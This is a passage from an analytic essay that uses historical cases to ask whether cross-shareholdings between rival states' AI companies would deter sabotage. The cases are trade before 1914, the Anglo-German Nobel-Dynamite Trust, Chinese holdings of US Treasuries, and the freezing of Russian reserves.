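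Germany and Russia are a harder case for the theory. They traded more with each other than any other two powers in the table, and they were the first great powers to declare war on each other. Alliances explain how they ended up on opposite sides of a Serbian dispute, but their trade still did not keep either one out of the war. Germany may not have been dragged in at all. Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that the Kaiser urged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia, although they think he expected Russia to stay out. They also cite Keir Lieber, a political scientist who argues that German leaders saw a chance to start a war they wanted. If Lieber is right, Germany would probably have been dangerous even without a reckless ally.

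### Expected trade and rising tariffs

Dale Copeland, another political scientist, argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect in future than the trade they have now. Leaders who expect good access to foreign markets and raw materials have a reason to keep the peace, but those who expect to be shut out may fight before their country grows weaker. Copeland has applied this to Germany before 1914, which traded heavily but feared that rival powers would cut it off from supplies and customers.

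He tested the theory on 40 crises and wars between great powers from 1790 to 1991 and found support for it in 86.7 percent of them. Benjamin Fordham objected in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) that this sample contains only periods that ended in a crisis or a war. It therefore cannot show how often leaders expected trade to decline and did not fight.

Gartzke (2017) raised a different problem in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*. If two rivals agree about the future, the one that expects to gain less from trade still has reason to worry about its relative position. If they disagree, peace depends on what each believes, and Copeland says little about where those beliefs come from.

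Copeland's theory still matters for stakes in AI projects, because governments may expect to lose them. In the earlier calculations, doubt about whether a stake would pay out only meant the stake had to be larger. But his theory implies that a government may have a reason to attack now if it expects that next year it will lose a supply it cannot replace, such as advanced chips.

Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney (2007) looked at barriers to trade instead of its volume. According to Gartzke and Lupu's summary, they found that states with less protection from foreign competition were less prone to conflict between 1865 and 1914. The idea is that protection enriches groups that depend on the state and weakens the exporters who would oppose a war. Tariffs between Germany and Russia were rising before 1914, which fits this idea. But governments may also raise tariffs because they expect to fight,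 and Gartzke and Lupu avoided using protection as a measure because they thought it was too closely related to the forces pushing states towards war.

### How much trade there was to lose

All these explanations assume that the belligerents would lose a great deal of trade by going to war. In *Commerce and Conflict*, Gowa and Hicks (2015) tested this with new trade data and found that countries at war replaced some of their lost trade by turning to other partners. The new arrangements were less efficient, but the cost of adjusting was small compared with the other costs of the war. Gowa and Hicks concluded that trade deters less when a country can reach other markets, and that 1914 is therefore not the great exception to the commercial peace that people have taken it to be.

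This can explain the decision to fight only if leaders foresaw it. Harcourt and his colleagues heard predictions of closed factories and starving workers, and they went to war anyway. Germany may have been more confident, since it could hope to keep trading through neutral countries and expected Britain to be one of them. The finding is more useful for measuring ties. When a rival considers an attack, only the part of the tie it cannot replace should count as a loss.

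Mulligan treats economic ties as a source of tension. As Germany's economy grew, the country became more vulnerable to others cutting off its trade or credit. After French capital left Berlin in 1911, the German government responded in part by enlarging its army. French governments directed loans towards the Russian and Serbian armed forces, and British planners studied how to use the navy and the financial system to ruin Germany's economy in a war, according to Engelsberg Ideas.

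Mulligan's account is compatible with Gartzke and Lupu's here. The withdrawal of French loans probably helped prevent a war in 1911 and also gave Germany a reason to arm before the next crisis. An economic threat may therefore work once and then leave the threatened state less willing to depend on its rival.

### Statistics on trade and war

Researchers have compared thousands of pairs of countries year by year, because a single war cannot show how often trade prevents one. John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1997) did this for 1950 to 1985, measuring trade as a share of national income. They found that pairs that depended more on trade with each other were less likely to come into military conflict. They have also suggested that the effect depends on democracy, and that Germany in 1914 was not democratic enough for trade to have this effect.

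Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached nearly the opposite result for 1870 to 1938. Extensive economic ties made militarised disputes more likely and had no effect on wars. Low to moderate ties made disputes less likely, especially when the two countries depended on each other equally. Her data covered 14,341 dyad-years (one pair of countries in one year), with 270 militarised disputes and 14 wars. She controlled for whether the two countries were neighbours, democracies or allies, and for their relative power.

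The results differ partly because Barbieri studied an earlier period and measured dependence by each partner's share of a country's total trade. Her finding on wars is weak evidence that trade makes no difference, because there was only about one war for every thousand dyad-years. The finding on disputes is more relevant to sabotage, which usually falls well short of war. It suggests closer ties could give rivals more to quarrel about.

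Countries that expect to fight may trade less, which would make trade seem to prevent conflict more than it does. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated the effects in both directions at once and found stronger evidence that conflict reduces trade than that trade reduces conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, replied that earlier work had not properly allowed for countries' size or power. When they corrected for this, trade again made conflict less likely, although conflict also reduced trade.

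Even if the effect is real, few rivals may trade enough for it to matter. Gartzke found that since the Second World War, fewer than 4 percent of pairs of countries have had enough trade for its loss to change the cost of a war fundamentally. A shareholding would have to be unusually large to have a greater effect than most trade does. But sabotage also costs much less than war, so a smaller loss might be enough to outweigh its benefits.

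### Rivals with less committed allies

Gartzke and Lupu (2014) applied their account of 1914 to modern Asia. They expected China and Japan to posture over disputed islands without using force, because both had so much trade to lose. They thought the greater danger came from countries with fewer economic reasons for restraint, such as North Korea, and from patrons who might feel unable to abandon them.

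The same difficulty would arise if America and China held large stakes in each other's AI companies. Some of their allies would own no shares in these companies, so they would lose no money by attacking a data centre. A patron might then have to choose between protecting its investment and supporting its ally. In 1914 Germany and Russia stood by their allies. Sabotage adds a further danger because a patron could encourage an ally to attack and then deny any involvement. Giving allies shares would reduce this risk only if they valued the shares more than the patron's goodwill.

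The outbreak of war in 1914 shows that a country can have nearly half its trade with a rival and still mobilise against it. It does not show that ties between the two main rivals would be useless. Germany and Russia stepped back from several earlier crises, and trade may have been one reason, although Gartzke and Lupu accept that they cannot prove it. The case also does not test government shareholdings of the kind Bostrom proposes.

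## The explosives trust owned by British and German shareholders

When Britain and Germany went to war, investors from both countries jointly owned a strategic business, the Nobel-Dynamite Trust. This London company, founded in 1886, owned explosives factories in both countries. It is a closer precedent for cross-ownership among AI companies than trade is, because each shareholder earned money from the factories in both countries.

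### How the trust came about

Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor of dynamite, had set up companies to make it in several countries. By the early 1880s German manufacturers were selling in Britain and its colonies, and dynamite prices were falling. The British Nobel company's export market was twice the size of its home market, so it had the most to gain from an agreement. The Germans expected to win more of the colonial trade and would have preferred a cartel of their own. They joined the agreement only after more than two years of negotiation and large British concessions, according to the economic historian Lundström in *Alfred Nobel’s dynamite companies*.

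The trust was a holding company, meaning that its business was to own shares in other companies. Owners of the British and German firms handed over their shares and received shares in the trust. *Ausländische Industrie-Gesellschaften*, the chapter on foreign companies in a German handbook for investors, gives the terms of this exchange and the trust's holdings shortly before the war:

| Company | Face value of one share | Trust shares received for it | Trust's holding in 1913, at face value |
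| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobel's Explosives, Glasgow | £10 | £25.00 | £799,730 |
| Dynamit AG, Hamburg | 500 marks | £47.38 | 11,995,000 marks |
| Deutsche Sprengstoff, Hamburg | 500 marks | £70.00 | 1,250,000 marks |
| Dresdner Dynamitfabrik, Dresden | 500 marks | £58.91 | 725,000 marks |
| Rheinische Dynamitfabrik, Opladen | 600 marks | £106.25 | 665,400 marks |

A pound was worth about 20 marks, so the German shares made up about 45 percent of the trust's holdings at face value, including its shares in two smaller British companies. An investor who had owned part of the Glasgow company now also owned part of the Hamburg one, and gained nothing when either took a customer from the other.

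The stated purpose was a steadier income. An explosion could close a factory for a long time, and the loss was easier to bear when the owners of several factories shared it. In 1889 the dynamite companies also agreed with a group of German gunpowder makers to pool their profits and divide them in fixed proportions, based on each firm's past earnings and prospects. The agreement was to run until the end of 1950.

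A minister told Parliament in June 1915 that the trust had nine British directors and five German ones (Hansard). Ownership was more evenly split. When the two sides separated, they planned for German investors to hand in between £1.5 million and £1.8 million of the £3 million of ordinary shares, which suggests that Germans owned at least half. Each side therefore had roughly the 50 percent stake that, in the earlier calculation, removes the profit from sabotage even for a rival that cares only about ending up better off than the other. But all the ordinary shares were worth only about £4.6 million at their 1914 price in Berlin, a tiny sum compared with the trade that both governments put at risk by fighting.

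The shareholders do not seem to have expected a break. Early in 1914 the trust offered them new shares at about one and a half times face value, with a deadline of 1 April. They bought the whole issue for about £1.1 million.

### The war divides the owners

On 31 August 1914 the trade minister, Walter Runciman, said he was directing companies not to pay dividends to people in enemy territory, according to Hansard. In September the Trading with the Enemy Act made it illegal to do business with the enemy. The trust's German directors resigned that month, according to Arming All Sides' *Ig-Nobel Dynamite Trust*, an account by campaigners against the arms trade that draws on British government papers.

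German shareholders had also become an embarrassment. In September, according to Hansard, an MP warned that a press campaign against British companies with German or Austrian shareholders was endangering about 8,000 jobs. In January 1915, the Glasgow company advertised in New Zealand that it was "as British an institution as the Bank of England" (*Nobel's Explosives*, Papers Past).

The trust's own net profit fell from about £359,000 in its April 1913 balance sheet to £57,000 in the year to April 1915. Nearly all its income that year was interest, and none came from its subsidiaries' dividends. It paid ordinary shareholders their usual 10 percent out of money set aside earlier.

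On 9 June 1915 Runciman told Parliament that the Home Office had given the trust permission to negotiate the disposal of its German shares (Hansard). A week later Thomas Macnamara, speaking for the Admiralty, said that the trust was taking steps to dissolve "of its own accord". Museum Wales' *Nobel Industries Ltd* credits the government with breaking it up. The owners negotiated the separation themselves, but they had little choice, since the law prevented the two halves from doing business with each other and they needed official permission to discuss separating.

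### Swapping the shares back

According to the German investors' handbook for the following year, the two sides agreed that a German investor would receive a 1,000-mark share in Dynamit AG, the largest of the German companies, for every £50 of trust shares. *Ausländische Industrie-Gesellschaften* gives 14 to 26 May 1915 as the period for handing in shares at banks in Berlin, Hamburg and Cologne. The exchange would go ahead only if investors handed in at least £1.5 million of trust shares and the companies' shareholders approved it by the end of July.

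Dynamit AG was to raise its capital to 36 million marks, exactly enough to exchange the maximum of £1.8 million at that rate. Investors would also receive 120 marks in cash with each new share, in place of earnings for 1914. *Ausländische Industrie-Gesellschaften* explains that shares already in Germany had priority, and that Germans whose shares were abroad had to wait until they could deliver them. The separation took effect from 1 January 1914, seven months before the war.

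In August, with the British government's approval, the trust arranged to sell its German assets to the Norddeutsche Bank in Hamburg. The bank would surrender £1.8 million of trust shares or pay compensation for any shortage, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Nobel Dynamite Trust* (1915). The Glasgow company took over the British assets and became a separate, all-British business, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Workers and Munitions* (1915). In November 1916 a trade minister told Parliament that the transfer had been "absolute" (Hansard).

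Arming All Sides describes how the British and German sides negotiated during the war. Dutch, Norwegian and British lawyers acted as intermediaries, and the two chairmen wrote to each other directly. Both sides worried that their own governments would interfere. The Board of Trade approved the final settlement on 15 June 1916, and the owners were to settle any remaining differences, with interest, after the war.

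According to the group, the Germans were to pay the British about 30 million marks, while the British paid the Germans between £1.5 million and £1.8 million. These figures are probably the face values of the shares exchanged rather than cash payments. At £50 of trust shares for every 1,000 marks of Dynamit AG shares, £1.5 million would bring exactly 30 million marks. The cash for 1914 would have been at most about 4.3 million marks.

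Arming All Sides also claims that, for the first two years of the war, shareholders on each side profited from the deaths of their own country's soldiers. The trust's British representatives warned the government in May 1915 about how the arrangement would look. But British companies could no longer pay dividends to people in Germany, and because the exchange was backdated, each side was entitled only to its own factories' profits for the whole war.

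As evidence of large wartime profits, the group cites the £1,136,000 of reserves that the Glasgow company's chairman reported in 1916. But the trust already had almost exactly that amount in reserves and share premiums in April 1915, so the money was probably not a result of the war, though the trust's British successor may well have prospered.

### Whether the shares were hostages

Most shareholders seem to have kept the value of their property. The Germans gave up their share of the British factories and received a larger share of the German ones, and the British did the reverse. If the Germans surrendered the full £1.8 million, they gave up 45 percent of the trust's share capital, counting preference shares, in exchange for companies that made up about 45 percent of its holdings. That looks fair, although face value is a poor guide to what a factory is worth.

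The British and German sides of the trust had at least one dispute, over payment for shares in Canadian Explosives Ltd. The British side owned 30 percent of the company and the German side 20 percent. The British bought the Germans out to avoid losing control of a company with important government contracts, and North American associates were to advance the money until the end of the war. But in 1925 the trust's liquidator reported that the Germans were threatening to sue because they still had not received full payment.

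The shares therefore did not work as mutual hostages, because neither side forfeited its holding by going to war. German investors in some other British companies did worse. In August 1916 Lewis Harcourt told Parliament that certain shares registered in a German company's name had passed to the Public Trustee, a British official, and that the government was still considering what to do with them (Hansard). The trust's owners probably avoided this because each side held something the other wanted, which made an exchange easy.

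This is partly hindsight. Shareholders in July 1914 could not have known they would get a fair exchange, and fear of losing everything might have given them a reason to oppose the war. But the compensation shows that such a loss was avoidable, so a government that studied the case would have less reason to fear one in a later war.

Sabotage would make an exchange of shares harder to arrange. In 1915 both sets of factories were running, and each side wanted its own back. If one AI company wrecked another's data centre, the victim would have no reason to swap its shares in a healthy rival for shares in its own damaged project, so the attacker would be left with the loss on its shares. The greater danger is an exchange before the attack, while both projects are still valuable. The trust's owners took about eight months to reach terms and nearly two years to settle, with their countries at war.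 Two governments still at peace could complete an exchange faster, and neither would then have any investment in the other's projects to lose.

### Factories that armed both sides

Shared ownership did not stop either group of companies from arming its own country. Macnamara told Parliament that the German companies were entitled to make explosives for their own government, and that the British government could not have prevented it. He added that the factories seemed to have exchanged only blasting materials for mining and other commercial uses, so neither country depended on the other for ammunition.

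He was answering a critic and said only that the British companies "appeared" to have made no ammunition for Germany. The evidence about wartime production is stronger. According to Lemmel's *Alfred Nobel in Krümmel*, Dynamit AG's factory at Krümmel, near Hamburg, grew from about 600 workers in the first decade of the century to 2,700 during the war, when it made explosives and ammunition parts. Deutsche Sprengstoff, another of the trust's former companies, made munitions with about 9,500 workers. In Britain, the Glasgow company was working at full pressure on army and navy orders by January 1915, and Nobel's built a large military explosives works at Pembrey in Wales that year, according to Museum Wales.

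The investors were entitled to profits from both countries, but each government controlled the factories on its own territory. A foreign shareholder in an AI company would probably have just as little power to stop the host country's armed forces from using the company's models. Each country could make its own explosives, so the separation did not deprive either army of essential supplies.

The Harvey United Steel Company was a second joint business among arms makers from rival states. It held patents for making armour plate and licensed them in several countries. Arming All Sides reports that the company's board had seven British directors, three French, two German and one Italian in May 1902. It also names the British arms manufacturer Albert Vickers as one of the company's chairmen and a shareholder in related foreign ventures. The directors' nationalities do not show how much of the company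 each country's investors owned.

The group dates the company from 1901 to 1913, although *Harvey United Steel Co*, on Grace's Guide, says it was still licensing armour processes in 1914. If it did close in 1913, it isn't evidence of how joint ownership fares in a war. Licensing was also a weak tie in one respect, because a steelmaker that has learned a process can keep using it after the partnership ends.

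The separation left Britain's explosives industry more national than before. According to Grace's Guide's *Nobel Industries*, Harry McGowan, a manager at the Glasgow company, used the break-up to merge nearly all of the country's explosives makers. The merged business began in 1918 and in 1926 became part of Imperial Chemical Industries, one of Britain's largest companies.

### The owners and the decision for war

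There is no evidence that the trust's owners tried either to prevent war in 1914 or to bring it about. Arming All Sides infers from the government papers that the trust had a huge influence on politicians. But the letters it describes were written during the war, and they concern permission to negotiate the separation of the British and German holdings and the terms for doing so. They show only that ministers were willing to help a major explosives supplier divide its ownership.

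People suspected arms makers of encouraging wars for profit, and several governments investigated after the First World War. A British royal commission reported in 1936. The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) judged that, apart from one bad case of attempted bribery, the abuses found among foreign arms firms had not been proved against British ones. This general judgment, made two decades later, does not settle what any one company did in 1914.

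Even if the owners had had more influence, it is unclear how they would have used it. War broke up their company, but it also brought enormous orders for explosives. *Pulver-, Sprengstoff- und Zündwaren-Fabriken*, the handbook's chapter on explosives makers, shows that Deutsche Sprengstoff's dividend rose from 20 percent in 1913 to 30 percent in each year from 1915 to 1917. Investors in an AI company with large military contracts could face a similar choice, since a conflict might cost them their foreign shares but make their domestic shares more valuable.

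## Chinese holdings of American government debt

In November 2013 China owned $1.32 trillion of US Treasury securities, according to the South China Morning Post. This financial stake in a rival was far larger than the Nobel trust's ordinary shares, which were worth less than £5 million when war broke out in 1914. If fear of losing money restrains governments, a stake that large should have restrained China.

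In 2004 Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called this relationship a "balance of financial terror". China could hurt America by selling its American bonds quickly, but this would also reduce the value of the bonds it still held. America was relying on the prospect of that loss to keep China lending. Summers accepted that China had little reason to sell but thought it imprudent to depend on this, as the economist Brad Setser recounted in *The balance of financial terror, circa August 9, 2007* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2007).

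### How China acquired the bonds

China sold much more to other countries than it bought from them, so its exporters brought home large amounts of foreign currency, much of it dollars. If they had exchanged it all for renminbi on the open market, the renminbi would have risen and Chinese goods would have become more expensive abroad. China's central bank prevented this by buying the dollars with newly created renminbi. It then sold its own bonds at home to take the extra renminbi out of circulation, since they might otherwise have caused inflation. It invested most of the dollars in American bonds.

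Setser estimated that by August 2007 China owned about $1 trillion of American bonds, equal to a third of its annual economic output. These holdings were a by-product of China's effort to keep its exports cheap, and nobody had designed them to keep the peace.

### What a rapid sale would do

A bond's payments are fixed, so a buyer who pays less for it earns a higher interest rate. A large Chinese sale would lower bond prices and raise the rates that the American government, companies and households pay on new loans. If China exchanged the proceeds for other currencies, the dollar would fall too.

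An example with invented numbers shows what the seller would lose. Suppose China owns $1 trillion of Treasury bonds that pay 4 percent a year and have five years left. It sells half of them, which raises interest rates from 4 to 5 percent and lowers the dollar by 10 percent. A bond that was worth $100 is now worth

4/1.05 + 4/1.05² + 4/1.05³ + 4/1.05⁴ + 104/1.05⁵ = $95.67.

If bond prices and the dollar fall steadily during the sale, China loses about 7 percent on the half it sells ($35 billion) and 14 percent on the half it keeps ($70 billion), measured in other currencies. Most of the $105 billion loss comes from the weaker dollar. China could recover about $20 billion of it by keeping the remaining bonds for five years, because the American government would then repay them at face value.

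The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, could cut short-term interest rates or create dollars to buy the bonds. Buying them would support their price, which would protect American borrowers but also let China sell on better terms. The purchases would probably weaken the dollar further, so China would lose more on its other dollar assets and its exporters would become less competitive. The Federal Reserve would have less freedom to take these steps when inflation was high. Yicai Global's *China Cuts US Treasury Holdings in September to Lowest Level in* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve was raising rates in September 2026 to curb inflation.

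Private investors might also buy what China sold. Alan Greenspan, a former Federal Reserve chairman, thought that if central banks switched their purchases from dollars to euros, American interest rates would rise by less than half a percentage point. Setser (2008), in *Sovereign Wealth and Sovereign Power*, objected that private investors might copy China and sell too.

### Which side would lose more

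Setser thought America would probably suffer more. Its households and banks had borrowed heavily, so a jump in interest rates could force many of them to sell assets at once. China was likely to lose money whatever it did, because it was holding the renminbi below its market value. When the renminbi rose, China's dollars would be worth less at home. Buying more dollars delayed this loss but made it larger. Setser calculated that if China's foreign holdings reached $3 trillion and the renminbi then rose by 33 percent, China would lose $1 trillion. This loss is a poor deterrent, because China could not avoid it by continuing to lend.

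China could also hurt America without dumping all its bonds. It could exchange riskier American bonds for Treasuries, which would disrupt one market without lowering the dollar, or it could stop buying. Setser cited as a precedent the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain, France and Israel occupied the area around the Suez Canal. The crisis caused a run on the pound, and America refused to help Britain defend its currency until it agreed to withdraw. Britain gave way, although America had sold only about $11 million of its sterling. But Britain was committed to a fixed exchange rate and could run out of reserves defending it, whereas America, as Setser acknowledged, lets the dollar float.

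Drezner (2009), in *Bad Debts*, concluded that policymakers had moderately exaggerated the power of creditors. He studied disputes over regulating sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and protecting Chinese investments in America. Lending made China better able to resist American pressure, but did not enable it to force America to change its policies.

Drezner (2010) told a congressional commission in *U.S. Debt to China* that the most China had obtained from lending to the United States was milder American language on human rights and a delay to a presidential meeting with the Dalai Lama. He also calculated that a 10 percent rise in the renminbi would reduce the value of China's reserves by the equivalent of 3 percent of its annual output. Lending gave China more influence over small countries. In 2007 it bought $300 million of Costa Rica's bonds and gave $150 million in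 aid, and in return Costa Rica switched its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing.

Drezner's cases show that China gained little by lending to America, but they do not directly show whether the loans made China less hostile. They may also understate China's influence. Setser suspected that American officials might quietly avoid policies that would upset an important creditor, even without a threat from China.

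China bought even more American bonds after Congress blocked an acquisition by CNOOC, a Chinese state oil company. In 2007 Setser attributed this patience to the influence of Chinese exporters. He thought China would be better off financially if it stopped lending, but its exporters would suffer if American demand fell. If he was right, access to American customers restrained China more than its bonds did.

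### The 2008 crisis as a test

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that dominated the American mortgage market, were close to failure by the summer of 2008. China held more than $375 billion in the bonds of such agencies, according to Duck of Minerva's *Henry Paulson as "The Stabilizer"* (2008).

Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary in 2008, later wrote that Russian officials had suggested to China that both countries sell large amounts of agency bonds. China declined, but Steil and Walker show in *The Dangers of Debt* that both countries sold anyway. Russia sold $170 billion during 2008, and China sold nearly $50 billion between June and the end of the year. Interest rates on agency bonds rose sharply relative to those on Treasuries. Financial firms that had used agency bonds as collateral for loans had to find more, which made the credit crisis worse.

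China's refusal is the best evidence that its holdings discouraged an attack, because China turned down a chance to pressure America during a crisis. But by Paulson's account, Russia proposed the sales to push the American government into guaranteeing the two companies' debts, rather than to harm America generally. A guarantee would also have protected any bonds that Russia and China still held.

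China's own sales look like an attempt to avoid losses. Its Treasury holdings rose that summer. *Foreign holdings of US Treasury debt fall as countries seek currency diversification* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times report, gives the September figure as $618 billion. China therefore seems to have moved some of its money into safer American debt. A worried investor can damage a rival's economy unintentionally, and the more it has invested, the more it can sell in a panic.

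The American government took control of both companies in September. Drezner wrote at the time that it did so partly to please foreign creditors, but he later argued that China's influence had not been decisive. Setser called this argument fair in a later Council on Foreign Relations article, because American investors also owned many of the bonds. He added that the Federal Reserve had made up for the lost Chinese demand. America was therefore better protected against a creditor's withdrawal than it would have been by fear of mutual ruin alone, although financial markets still suffered badly before the rescue.

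### Where the holdings went

China's recorded Treasury holdings fell to $564 billion in September 2026, the lowest since July 2008 and 57 percent below the 2013 peak. The true total is uncertain because the U.S. Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities* relies mainly on reports from American custodians, which hold bonds for investors. If China keeps bonds with a custodian in Belgium, for example, the figures may count them as Belgian.

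| Country in the official figures | September 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | $699 billion | $659 billion | $564 billion |
| Belgium | $464 billion | $472 billion | $508 billion |
| Canada | $476 billion | $436 billion | $468 billion |

The September 2026 figures for Belgium and Canada come from Yicai's Chinese-language report *中国继续大减美债 比利时和加拿大加仓* (2026). Canada's total was $169 billion five years earlier. In the Fortune article *Official data show China is dumping more U.S. Treasury debt*, Ma (2026) raised the possibility that much of the increase belonged to China. According to Econbrowser's *NYT* (2026), Setser estimates that the official data omit $300 billion to $400 billion of Chinese holdings. Adding this to China's official September figure gives about $860 billion to $960 billion.

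However, hidden accounts in Belgium and Canada cannot explain most of the latest decline. China's recorded holdings fell by $135 billion in the year to September 2026, while those of Belgium and Canada together rose by only $36 billion. Some of the fall came from lower bond prices, since the holdings are recorded at market value. One index of American government bonds fell 2.2 percent in September. If China's bonds fell by the same percentage, lower prices account for about half of the $27 billion drop in its holdings that month.

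Chinese analysts attribute the longer decline partly to diversification, and note that a country's holdings also fall when it does not replace matured bonds. *中 보유 美 국채 18년 만에 최저⋯"금·주식으로 투자 다변화* (정, 2026), a Korean article on a Financial Times analysis, says that China has moved money into gold, American agency bonds and shares. It also reports that China fears America would freeze its dollar assets in a conflict, as Western governments froze Russia's in 2022. The decline began more than eight years before that freeze, so this fear cannot explain all of it.

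Moving reserves into gold can be a preparation for war. In 1906 and 1907, the central banks of France and Germany helped the Bank of England through a financial crisis. But after the Morocco crisis of 1911, Drezner recounts, Germany's central bank began to hoard gold in case of armed conflict. China's gold purchases may have a similar purpose, but a cautious investor might also buy gold after years of depending heavily on one currency.

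### Whether the decline removes a restraint

China's economy now produces roughly $20 trillion a year. Its recorded Treasuries are worth about 3 percent of that, or nearly 5 percent with the upper estimate of hidden holdings. In 2007, all its American bonds were worth about a third of its annual output. This comparison overstates the decline, because the current figures leave out China's other American bonds. But a loss on its Treasuries would matter much less to China now than it would have then.

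China also has less power to disrupt the bond market. It owns about 6 percent of the $9.24 trillion of foreign-held Treasuries, according to the official figures. A sudden sale would therefore be less dangerous, and China would lose less by making one. The smaller holding also gives China somewhat less reason to refrain from other hostile acts, including sabotage of an AI project, but does not make those acts any harder to carry out.

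The decline took 13 years and did not cause a financial crisis. China could reduce its exposure gradually by letting bonds mature and spending the proceeds elsewhere, at far less cost than the rapid sale in the example. The balance of financial terror could therefore discourage China from selling everything in a few weeks, but not from preparing over several years to do without the bonds.

### Debt, equity and the peace

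China and America did not go to war while these holdings were large, but both had nuclear weapons, which made war far more dangerous than any loss on bonds. America was also much stronger militarily, and China relied on American customers. It is hard to tell whether the bonds also helped prevent war. American officials were already worried about Chinese cyberattacks when Drezner testified in 2010, so the holdings had not convinced them that China would avoid covert hostility.

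A bond also gives its owner less of a stake in a rival's success than a share does. The economist Garett Jones describes a bank with $1 trillion of assets, funded by $600 billion of deposits, $300 billion of bonds and $100 billion of shares. If the assets lose $50 billion in value, the shareholders' claim falls by half, but the bank can still repay every bond in full. If the assets gain $50 billion, the shareholders get the whole gain.

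The difference is even greater for Treasuries, because the American government borrows in a currency it can create. If China set American AI back by six months, it would still receive every payment on its bonds. Their price might even rise, since slower growth tends to lower interest rates and frightened investors often buy Treasuries. China could then profit from its attack, whereas the attack would immediately hurt a shareholder in the AI company. The long peace between America and its largest creditors is therefore weak evidence of how well equity would deter sabotage.

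Shares are also harder than bonds to give up unnoticed. A bondholder can wait for repayment, but the owner of a large stake in an AI company would have to find buyers.

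## The freezing and seizure of assets after Russia invaded Ukraine

Russia, like China, kept much of its national savings in Western bonds and bank deposits. Its central bank held about $630 billion of reserves when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and within days the European Union, America and their allies froze nearly half of them. These reserves belonged to the state that chose to go to war, whereas in 1914 merchants and bankers had the most to lose. Russia's leaders invaded anyway, and they have fought on for more than four years without getting the money back.

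### What each side held in the other

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Russia's central bank had given up consumption at home to build up its reserves, so that the country could cope if it lost its oil revenue. Both insiders and foreigners spoke of "fortress Russia".

Western companies owned a lot of property in Russia when it invaded Ukraine. The business scholars Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani counted 1,404 companies from the EU and the G7 group of rich democracies with subsidiaries there at the time. BP owned nearly 20 percent of Rosneft, the state-controlled oil company. The European Commission put EU investors' direct investment in Russia at €311 billion in 2019, more than twice Russian investment in the EU, although some of that money belonged to Russians who had routed it through countries such as Cyprus.

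Russia also supplied about 45 percent of the EU's imported gas in 2021. Much of it came by pipeline and could not be redirected to Asia, so each side would have struggled to replace the other.

None of this prevented the invasion, but most of these ties were with countries that Russia was not attacking. They could restrain Russia only if it expected those countries to punish it on Ukraine's behalf, even though doing so would hurt them too. Owning shares in a rival AI company would restrain a company more directly, because it would own part of the business it was sabotaging.

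Europe's reliance on Russian gas may even have encouraged Russia to expect a mild response. European governments left gas out of their early sanctions, and Russia later cut the supply itself. It demanded payment in roubles, and when Poland and Bulgaria refused, Gazprom, the state gas company, stopped deliveries to them in April 2022. By the end of August, Gazprom had also stopped sending gas to Germany through Nord Stream, a month before explosions wrecked the pipeline.

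The cost to Europe was immediate. Member states spent more than €365 billion between 2022 and 2024 to soften the effect of high energy prices, according to *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025). Russia's loss came later, because high prices at first made up for the gas it no longer sold. Gazprom lost 629 billion roubles in 2023, its first annual loss in more than 20 years. A government that expects a short war may give little weight to a loss that comes in the second year.

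### Whether Russia's leaders expected the freeze

In March 2022 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told students in Moscow that nobody predicting Western sanctions could have imagined the asset freeze. The Washington Examiner's *Russian senior official admits Western sanctions caught country off guard* treats this as an admission that Russia was unprepared. But Lavrov also called the freeze theft, so he had a reason to make it sound outrageous.

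Russia's reserves look like those of a government that feared American sanctions and thought Europe would not join them. Russia had cut the dollar's share from about 46 percent at the start of 2018 to 11 percent at the start of 2022, but it held 34 percent in euros. It kept 22 percent in gold, stored at home, and 17 percent in Chinese renminbi, both beyond Western reach. Before the invasion, Western governments had threatened severe sanctions but had not said publicly that they would freeze the reserves.

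A clear warning might not have stopped the war. Russia's leaders seem to have expected a quick victory, and they might have hoped to recover any frozen assets afterward. A warning could also have given them time to move the assets.

### From freezing reserves to confiscating them

The EU first banned transactions in the reserves of Russia's central bank, according to *Immobilised Russian assets* by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Russia still owned the assets but could not use or move them. According to Meduza's *Four EU countries push Brussels to reopen the frozen Russian assets debate* (2026), Western countries froze €260 billion, of which about €193 billion is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

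When one of the frozen bonds matures, its issuer repays Euroclear. Euroclear can't pass the cash on to Russia, so it keeps the cash and earns interest by investing it. At the end of June 2026, sanctioned Russian assets, including some that belonged to private owners, made up €202 billion of Euroclear Bank's €241 billion balance sheet, as Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) shows.

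The second step was to use that interest for Ukraine's benefit. In 2024 the EU ordered depositories to set aside their extra earnings and then to hand over most of the profit, which helps to arm Ukraine. In the EU's view this confiscates nothing, because the Russian central bank has only a claim on Euroclear and does not own the accumulated cash. Euroclear earned €6.9 billion from the assets in 2024, €5 billion in 2025 and €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (Мамаев, 2026) puts the total passed to the European Commission at about €8 billion.

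Lending against the assets raises more money at once. In 2024 the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from future profits on the frozen reserves. The European Commission later proposed a much larger "reparations loan". The EU would borrow Euroclear's accumulated cash and lend it to Ukraine, which would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would keep its claim on Euroclear, but the cash behind that claim would have gone to Ukraine.

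Belgium blocked this plan because it feared legal claims from Russia. If a court or a peace settlement had required Euroclear to repay Russia while Ukraine still had the money, Euroclear's capital of about €9.2 billion would have covered less than 5 percent of the €202 billion. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, was still warning in November 2026 that giving up the assets could bankrupt the company, according to Москва 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026).

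Confiscating the principal would permanently end Russia's ownership. The EU has not done this, partly because international law gives central-bank reserves strong immunity. A 2024 law lets the American president confiscate Russian state assets, but only a few billion dollars of the reserves are in America.

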